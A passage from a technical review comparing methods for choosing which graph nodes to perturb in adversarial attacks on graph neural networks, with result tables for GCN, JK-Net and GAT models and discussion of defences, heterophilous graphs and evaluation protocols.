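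| 30% | Cora, JKNetMaxpool | 73.0 | 77.1 | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
| 30% | Citeseer, GCN | 71.1 | 72.4 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| 30% | Citeseer, JKNetMaxpool | 61.2 | 68.2 | 48.2 | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| 30% | Pubmed, GCN | 80.0 | 80.0 | 75.9 | 75.2 | 74.5 |
| 30% | Pubmed, JKNetMaxpool | 77.0 | 78.5 | 70.8 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

Ma and colleagues report that both new methods beat every baseline in 15 of 18 settings. But in the published numbers, which are rounded to one decimal place, at least one of the two methods ties with GC-RWCS or does worse in four settings, three of them on Citeseer at the 10% cap.

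The new methods improve on GC-RWCS by a point or two in most settings, while GC-RWCS improved on RWCS by as much as 20 points. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from no longer counting the same affected nodes repeatedly, and the exact form of the correction matters much less. The InfMax methods have fewer settings to choose, and they match or beat GC-RWCS without excluding neighbours, possibly because they keep the actual influences instead of zeros and ones.

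The stronger perturbation also favoured the set-based methods. On Cora with the GCN at the 10% cap, Ma and colleagues found that GC-RWCS beat RWCS by 2.0 points in the 2020 set-up and by 5.7 points with λ = 10 and the separately trained models. Its lead over choosing nodes by degree grew from 0.4 to 3.4 points. These larger leads fit the threshold account, although the change in the source of the perturbation may also have contributed.

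### GAIM: choosing nodes and feature changes together

All these methods add the same vector to every node they select. GAIM, the attack by Yang and colleagues, instead chooses the nodes and a separate feature change for each of them in one procedure. The attacker trains a surrogate GNN on the same graph to stand in for the model under attack. The surrogate has no ReLUs, so its logits are linear in the features, and it is simple to calculate the most damaging permitted change for one candidate node and one affected node.

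In GAIM, a candidate's score is the number of nodes it could push into one common wrong class. Yang and colleagues require a common class because alterations that push nodes towards different classes can cancel out when combined. They also count each affected node for only one candidate, which discounts overlap much as GC-RWCS does. Like GC-RWCS, GAIM doesn't count errors that need the combined influence of two perturbed nodes.

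GAIM estimates both parts of the threshold θ_j from the surrogate instead of assuming a distribution. Ma and colleagues had similarly suggested using a few queries to the model to estimate the distribution of θ.

The table compares GAIM with the older methods in the rerun by Yang and colleagues described earlier.

| Graph and model | Random | RWCS | GC-RWCS | InfMax-Unif | InfMax-Norm | GAIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
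| Cora, GCN | 82.6 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 67.6 |
| Cora, JKNetMaxpool | 79.5 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 64.6 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 70.9 | 69.9 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 57.1 |
| Citeseer, JKNetMaxpool | 70.5 | 69.2 | 59.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 51.1 |
| Pubmed, GCN | 81.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 61.1 |
| Pubmed, JKNetMaxpool | 79.1 | 82.3 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 84.0 | 52.4 |

GAIM was clearly the strongest attack in all six settings. On Citeseer, the set-based methods again beat RWCS by several points. On Cora, they did no better than random choice. On Pubmed, both InfMax methods had the same problem already noted for GC-RWCS. The Cora graph here has 2,485 nodes instead of 2,708, which might explain part of the conflict with the results of Ma and colleagues. But the Pubmed graph has the same number of nodes in all three papers.

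GAIM's advantage also comes largely from tailoring the alterations to each node rather than from choosing better nodes. On Cora with the GCN, accuracy was 82.6% with random choice, 67.4% with the full GAIM method, and 77.7% when Yang and colleagues made GAIM use one shared alteration for all nodes. About two thirds of GAIM's lead over random choice disappears without the tailoring. On Citeseer with JKNetMaxpool, the shared-alteration version left accuracy at 57.4%, less than two points below InfMax-Norm. Accuracy was about four points higher on average when GAIM dropped the requirement of a common wrong class.

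Yang and colleagues left RWCS and the set-based methods out of their tests on two larger graphs, Flickr and Reddit, because they thought these methods required too much computation. They were wrong about RWCS. On Reddit, which has about 233,000 nodes and 11.6 million edges, four rounds of its update take roughly 94 million multiplications. PageRank, which they did run, repeats nearly the same update more times. The objection is stronger for GC-RWCS and the InfMax methods, which need the influence of individual nodes on one another. A full table of these influences for Reddit would have 54 billion entries.

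GAIM appears to be the latest attack tested against these scores. Xaviar and Ardakanian compare their more recent sensor attack mainly with random selection and variants of Nettack. The conflict over Pubmed and Cora therefore remains unresolved.

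## Where the heuristics hold: models, graphs and evaluation choices

Most of the evidence so far comes from GCNs and JK-Nets that classify documents in three citation graphs. The matrix M describes a model that averages over neighbours with fixed weights, and the thresholds for an error depend on how influence spreads through the graph. A different model or a denser graph can therefore change which nodes are worth altering.

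### Attention networks

A graph attention network (GAT) learns how much weight each node gives to each neighbour. For every edge, it computes a score from the current feature vectors of the two nodes, and a softmax turns the scores around node j into weights that sum to 1. Influence still follows a random walk, but the step probabilities are the attention weights instead of 1/d_j. An attacker without the model cannot compute these weights, so M, which treats all neighbours alike, is only a proxy.

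The attack also changes the weights, because they depend on the features. Suppose node j has degree 5 and gives itself and its four neighbours a weight of 0.2 each. If the perturbation raises one neighbour's score by 2, that neighbour's weight becomes e²/(e² + 4) = 0.65. If it lowers the score by 2, the weight drops to 0.03. The same ε could therefore give the altered nodes far more or far less influence than M predicts.

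In 2020 Ma and colleagues tested their selection rules on a GAT. The table shows its percentage accuracy at the 30% cap.

| Selection rule | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.8 | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| Random | 73.9 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| PageRank | 82.4 | 74.2 | 79.1 |
| RWCS | 82.5 | 73.9 | 77.9 |
| Degree | 69.8 | 67.9 | 71.2 |
| Betweenness | 67.3 | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| GC-RWCS | 63.0 | 61.9 | 68.9 |

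The methods rank in much the same order as for the JK-Nets. On Cora, random choice lowered the model's accuracy by 13.9 points, while RWCS and PageRank each lowered it by just over 5. At the 10% cap, RWCS lowered accuracy more than random choice did on all three graphs, by 0.8 to 4.5 points. GC-RWCS lowered accuracy the most at every cap on every graph.

In 2021, Ma and colleagues repeated the test with a perturbation built from separately trained GCNs. On Cora at the 30% cap, accuracy was 74.1% under random choice, 81.9% under both PageRank and RWCS, and 61.5% under GC-RWCS. All were within two percentage points of the 2020 figures, even though the perturbation was ten times as strong.

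GC-RWCS may still work against models with attention because it relies less on the exact weights. Attention weights are always positive, so for walks of the same length, the matrix of true influences has zeros in the same places as M^L. In a row with 30 or fewer nonzero entries, GC-RWCS uses only the positions of the zeros. RWCS, the plain column sum, adds up the weights themselves, so errors in them affect it directly. But GC-RWCS also beats RWCS against GCNs, which M describes much better than it describes GATs, so the GAT results don't show how much this tolerance for inaccurate weights matters.

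### Why some models lose more accuracy

A NeurIPS reviewer asked Ma and colleagues why their attacks hurt the two-layer GCN less than the seven-layer JK-Nets. The published paper doesn't explain the difference. The table also includes the GAT and shows how many points of accuracy each model lost at the 10% cap in 2020.

| Graph and selection rule | GCN | JKNetConcat | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random | 4.3 | 17.4 | 14.9 |
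| Cora, GC-RWCS | 7.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 |
| Citeseer, random | 3.8 | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| Citeseer, GC-RWCS | 10.0 | 26.3 | 18.6 |
| Pubmed, random | 3.7 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Pubmed, GC-RWCS | 8.4 | 23.7 | 26.3 |

An obvious explanation is that a perturbation travels up to seven edges in a JK-Net but only two in the GCN. The size of the losses supports this. The attacker alters 1% of the nodes, so if the test nodes are typical of the graph, each point of lost accuracy means about one extra error per altered node. On Cora, altering randomly chosen nodes caused about 17 extra errors per altered node in JKNetConcat. Cora nodes have 3.9 neighbours on average, and those below the cap have fewer. An altered node and its neighbours therefore total fewer than five nodes on average, so most of the 17 errors must be at least two edges away.

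The GAT's results make depth a less convincing explanation. It lost over three times as much accuracy as the GCN on Cora and Pubmed under either rule, although GATs for these graphs usually have two layers, like the GCN. If this one did too, something other than reach must explain its larger losses, possibly attention shifting towards the altered nodes.

Another possibility is that some models amplify the perturbation more. The shift in the logits depends on the product of the weight matrices as well as on M^L, and a seven-layer model has more weight matrices to multiply. Greater amplification would lower the thresholds even for nearby nodes. The way a JK-Net combines its layers could have a similar effect. In JKNetMaxpool, for example, a large positive shift in any one layer can reach the output.

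The perturbation is not the main cause of the gap between the GCN and the JK-Nets. In 2020 the vector used against each model came from that model's own gradients, which might have worked better against some models than others. In 2021 Ma and colleagues used one vector per graph for all models and derived it from GCNs, which should have favoured attacks on the GCN. With randomly chosen nodes at the 10% cap, the GCN still lost only 7.9 points on Cora, compared with 15.4 for JKNetMaxpool and 16.2 for the GAT. On Citeseer, however, the GAT lost less than the GCN, 4.0 points compared with 5.3. Training GCNs with two to seven layers and attacking the same nodes in each would separate the effect of depth from the other differences between the models.

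### Robust aggregation

Some models limit how far any one neighbour can shift a node's numbers. Suppose a node and its four neighbours hold the values 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the attacker adds 100 to the neighbour whose value is 3. The average rises from 5 to 25, but the median rises only from 5 to 6. A larger change would raise the average further and leave the median at 6.

Two defences, GNNGuard and RUNG, keep a weighted average but reduce the weight of neighbours that differ from the node, to zero if the difference is large enough. The influence matrix then depends on the features as well as the graph, so it changes with the strength of the perturbation. This undermines the argument that a node's logits eventually grow in proportion to R_j, the total influence it receives from the altered nodes. Once the perturbation is strong enough, an altered node no longer influences its neighbours,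 and the attacker does better with a smaller change.

In the extreme case, altered nodes have no effect on the model's predictions for their neighbours, leaving nothing for column sums and PageRank to predict. Each altered node can then cause only one error, its own, and an attack on 1% of the nodes lowers accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 gives evidence on both defences, though for attacks that change edges rather than features. It covers six published attacks and a simple baseline that picks edges using only the nodes' degrees and features. The researchers tuned every model on clean data before attacking it. They split each graph randomly five times, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and did three runs per split. The attacker knows the training data and labels and builds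 a surrogate model, but doesn't see the model under attack.

The table shows the percentage of target nodes that the model misclassified when the attacker could change one edge per target after the model was trained. In the Squirrel graph, linked nodes tend to have different classes. FGA and PR-BCD use gradients of a surrogate model.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GNNGuard | Squirrel, GCN | Squirrel, RUNG |
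|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 6.7 | 62.4 | 1.9 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 8.1 | 69.9 | 1.7 |
| Simple baseline | 13.2 | 6.3 | 24.9 | 2.1 |

Against GNNGuard, the sophisticated attacks did little better than the baseline. RUNG was much less effective when the attacker changed the graph before training. In that setting, FGA flipped 20.5% of the targets on Squirrel. Ngo and colleagues left out attacks designed to defeat a particular defence's core mechanism, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage.

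On Chameleon, another graph whose linked nodes tend to differ in class, the GNNGuard defence removed every edge. The influence matrix M then becomes the identity matrix, and every node has a column sum of 1. All attacks had a success rate of zero, because changing edges cannot affect a model that ignores them. This rate does not measure the model's overall accuracy, since the benchmark attacks only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack.

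Neither the benchmark nor the two papers by Ma and colleagues tested nodes chosen by RWCS or PageRank against these defences. An attacker who knew that the model used similarity-based weights could estimate those weights from the features and use the column sums of the resulting matrix instead of those of M^L. This would account for links the model already ignores, but the attacker would have to keep the altered nodes similar enough to their neighbours.

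### Synthetic graphs

The plain column sum did better on the two artificial graphs mentioned earlier than on the citation graphs. Ma and colleagues generated the artificial graphs with the Barabási–Albert preferential attachment model, in which a node's chance of gaining a new link is proportional to its degree. A node's label depends on whether a weighted sum of features over the node and its neighbours is positive. The table gives a GCN's accuracy under four of the rules.

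| Graph and cap | Random | Degree | PageRank | RWCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First graph, 10% | 79.3 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 74.9 |
| First graph, 20% | 80.3 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 78.8 |
| First graph, 30% | 81.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| Second graph, 10% | 82.4 | 77.4 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| Second graph, 20% | 79.6 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| Second graph, 30% | 82.2 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 80.0 |

Without an attack, accuracy was 83.6% on the first graph and 85.2% on the second. PageRank beat random choice in all six settings and RWCS in five. On the first graph at the 10% cap, RWCS lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, twice as much as random choice.

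The structure of these graphs may explain why. The growth process normally produces a single connected graph with short paths and no separate communities. High-scoring nodes are then less likely to be the centres of small isolated clusters, which make the column sum less effective in the example of two stars and a tree. The tests also used only GCNs, while on the citation graphs random choice beat RWCS by a wide margin mainly in attacks on the JK-Nets and the GAT.

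The results are noisier than their standard errors suggest. On the second graph, accuracy under random choice was 79.6% at the 20% cap, but 82.4% and 82.2% at the other two caps, one looser and one tighter. The standard errors were 0.4 points or less, and there is no obvious reason for random choice to do so much more damage at the 20% cap. Each row comes from only one graph, so differences of about a point between the rules mean little.

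### Heterophilous and dense graphs

Citation graphs are homophilous, meaning that linked documents tend to share a class. Ma and colleagues did not test their scores in either paper on heterophilous graphs, where neighbours tend to belong to different classes.

The formula for influence contains no class labels, so for a GCN the column sums measure the same thing on homophilous and heterophilous graphs. The effect of that influence can differ, however. If neighbours belong to a mixture of classes, a high-scoring node is less likely to be surrounded by nodes of the class the perturbation favours, which would make the column sum more useful for choosing targets. But a GCN may classify nodes in heterophilous graphs poorly even without an attack, which leaves fewer correct predictions to overturn.

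The heuristics could work less well for models designed for heterophily, because some of these models give neighbours negative weights. Suppose a layer subtracts half of the neighbours' average from half of a node's own features. In a star with four leaves, raising the centre by 1 shifts the centre by 0.5 and each leaf by −0.5. These shifts sum to −1.5, and their absolute values sum to 2.5. The plain one-step column sum is 2.20, with all influence counted as positive. A single score can't describe the damage, because the same ε now pushes the centre towards one class and the leaves away from it.

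Edge attacks give some indication of how much a ranking of methods can change between graphs. Ngo and colleagues ranked seven methods by average success against undefended models. Nettack's average rank was about 1.6 on the homophilous graphs and 5.5 on the heterophilous ones, while the simple baseline went from 6.3 to 2.3. Success on citation graphs is therefore a poor guide to success on heterophilous ones.

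Class mixing may not be the only reason. Chameleon has 2,277 nodes and 36,101 edges, and Squirrel has 5,201 nodes and 217,073 edges. If the edges run both ways, nodes have on average about 32 neighbours in Chameleon and 83 in Squirrel, compared with 3.9 in Cora. Any comparison with the citation graphs therefore also reflects this difference in density.

Graph density also affects the scores. The average of R_j over all nodes is the sum of the altered nodes' column sums divided by the number of nodes. If the attacker alters 1% of the nodes and their column sums average 1, the mean of R_j is 0.01 on any graph. In a sparse graph, much of this influence falls on a few nodes, while many others receive none. In a dense, well-connected graph, most nodes receive close to 0.01, so the attack succeeds almost everywhere if their thresholds are below that value and almost nowhere if they are above it.

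Choosing well-separated nodes would then bring little benefit, because every choice reaches most of the graph. The attacker would do best to raise the total influence, as the plain column sum does. RWCS might therefore come closer to the set-based methods on dense graphs, but this prediction needs testing.

Many attacks are hard to run on large graphs. The benchmark includes OGB-arXiv, which has 169,343 nodes and 1,166,243 edges. With a limit of 120 hours, Ngo and colleagues could fully evaluate only three of the seven methods on it, against two types of model. The strongest, SGA, saves computation by working with a small subgraph around each target. It flipped a GCN's predictions for 37% of the targets with one edge per target, and for 59% with five.

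RWCS would not have this difficulty, because four rounds of its update on OGB-arXiv take about ten million multiplications. But the largest graph Ma and colleagues tested was Pubmed, and GC-RWCS might need new settings on much larger graphs. In a large graph where nodes average 14 neighbours, a four-step walk can reach thousands of nodes, and the usual cutoff, keeping only 30 influences per node, would discard nearly all of them.

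### What the attacker must know about the features

A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2020 paper by Ma and colleagues objected that the attack was "not truly black-box" because the perturbation vector came from the model's gradients. Ma and colleagues argue in the paper that the vector uses very little gradient information, and that domain knowledge would usually supply as much. In later experiments, they took the vector from separately trained models.

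For Cora, specifying 28 of 1,433 features and a direction for each takes only about 223 bits, or 28 bytes. But this choice largely determines the sign of C, the constant in Proposition 1, and so whether altering a high-scoring node raises or lowers the loss.

The later version doesn't require the victim model, but it still requires labels. Ma and colleagues trained the substitute GCNs on the same graphs, using different splits of the nodes. An attacker who did this would need the correct classes of many nodes, whereas the original setting assumes no access to the training labels. The attacker might label some accounts or documents by hand, but the experiments don't show how many labels would be enough.

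### Nodes to alter and nodes that are easy to mislead

Column sums and PageRank rank the nodes an attacker might alter, not the nodes whose predictions are easiest to change. A node with high degree can influence many others, but its own prediction is harder to change because it draws on many neighbours.

In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, poisoning attacks caused between 5% and 28% of the high-degree targets to be misclassified, depending on the method, across four undefended models and three citation graphs. The attacks succeeded much more often on nodes with small margins, like the low-degree nodes discussed earlier.

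Success rates therefore depend on which targets the researchers choose. Many studies follow Nettack's original protocol and attack 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues use 50. They keep the two groups chosen by margin, cut the random group to ten, and add the ten nodes with the highest degree and the ten with the lowest. They argue that the usual protocol underrepresents well-connected nodes and so exaggerates how vulnerable GNNs are.

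Attack success also depends on the model's settings. For SGA's poisoning attacks on one type of GNN, the misclassification rate differed by an average of 15 percentage points between a tuned model and one with fixed settings. Tuned models were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer, but some were more robust on Pubmed.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, studied which new edges do the most harm to a given target. Their attacker adds edges after training and may add as many as the target already has. They attacked 1,000 random test nodes in the largest component of each citation graph. They score a possible edge between target u and another node v by its "link noise":

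link noise = (dissimilarity of u and v) / √((d_u + 1)(d_v + 1))

The dissimilarity is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities that a surrogate GCN predicts for the two nodes. The denominator comes from Kipf and Welling's neighbour weights, with each degree increased by 1 for the new edge. One version of the attack, NGA, adds the edges with the highest scores. NMA shortlists edges by score, then repeatedly adds the one that most reduces the surrogate's confidence in the right class. NMAB also keeps several promising combinations of edges at each step instead of only the best one.

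The table shows the percentage of targets that each attack flipped.

| Attack | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GAT | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGA | 74.7 | 46.3 | 62.2 | 60.2 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| NMA | 93.6 | 60.8 | 93.4 | 63.7 | 98.0 | 88.7 |
| NMAB | 96.8 | 65.8 | 95.3 | 67.0 | 98.4 | 89.5 |
| Nettack | 90.4 | 73.9 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 96.8 | 91.1 |

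The GAT resisted new edges better than the GCN in every case, but altered features hurt it more than they hurt the GCN on Cora and Pubmed, so resistance to one kind of attack does not guarantee resistance to the other.

The most effective edges led to poorly connected nodes of other classes. The nodes NMA selected had an average of 1.66 neighbours on Cora, 1.60 on Citeseer and 1.15 on Pubmed, while the averages for the whole graphs were 4.08, 3.48 and 4.50. At most 1% of the selected nodes shared the target's class.

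These figures, which Fang and colleagues take as support for their theory, partly follow from the method, because the shortlist already favours dissimilar nodes of low degree and the attack could hardly have chosen others. NMA's success rates are better evidence. Nettack searches nearly all possible edges, yet NMA beat it against the GCN on all three graphs, so the shortlist seems to lose little of value. However, the comparison gives NMA an advantage, because its surrogate was a GCN while Nettack used a simpler linear model.

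The preference for low-degree nodes differs from what RWCS recommends because the two attacks have different aims. An attacker who alters features to cause errors anywhere benefits from a node with many neighbours. An attacker who links a node to one target gains nothing from that node's other neighbours, and under Kipf and Welling's weights, those neighbours reduce the node's influence on the target. If the target has degree 5 after the attack, a new neighbour of degree 3 gets a weight of 1/√15 ≈ 0.26, and one of degree 51 gets 0.06. With plain averaging, both would get 0.2.

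Fang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a one-layer GCN in which each node's features encode its class. If their example is extended to several new edges, the number needed to flip the target's prediction rises with the degree of the nodes they connect it to. Suppose the target has four neighbours, all of its own class, and the average degree is 5, counting self-loops. Flipping its prediction takes four new edges to nodes of one other class if those nodes have degree 2 before the attack, but 11 if they have degree 20. The study covers only homophilous graphs, and Fang and colleagues warn that the findings may not extend to heterophilous ones, where models usually aggregate differently.

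Differences in evaluation can affect results more than differences between attacks. On Cora, Nettack changed a GCN's predictions for 90% of targets in the study by Fang and colleagues, but for 30% in the benchmark when it could change only one edge per target. The benchmark also chose its targets differently and tuned its models.

Comparisons with the feature attacks need similar care. Ma and colleagues measured accuracy on all test nodes rather than on chosen targets, but their results mostly describe poorly connected nodes because these make up most of a citation graph. Their misclassification rates also include nodes the model got wrong before the attack. On Cora at the 10% cap, the GCN's net loss under GC-RWCS was about 8% of the nodes it had classified correctly, and this is the figure to compare with the benchmark's 30%. The attacks still differ, because the benchmark's attacker changes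 an edge for each target separately, while the feature attack produced all its errors by altering a single set of 27 nodes.
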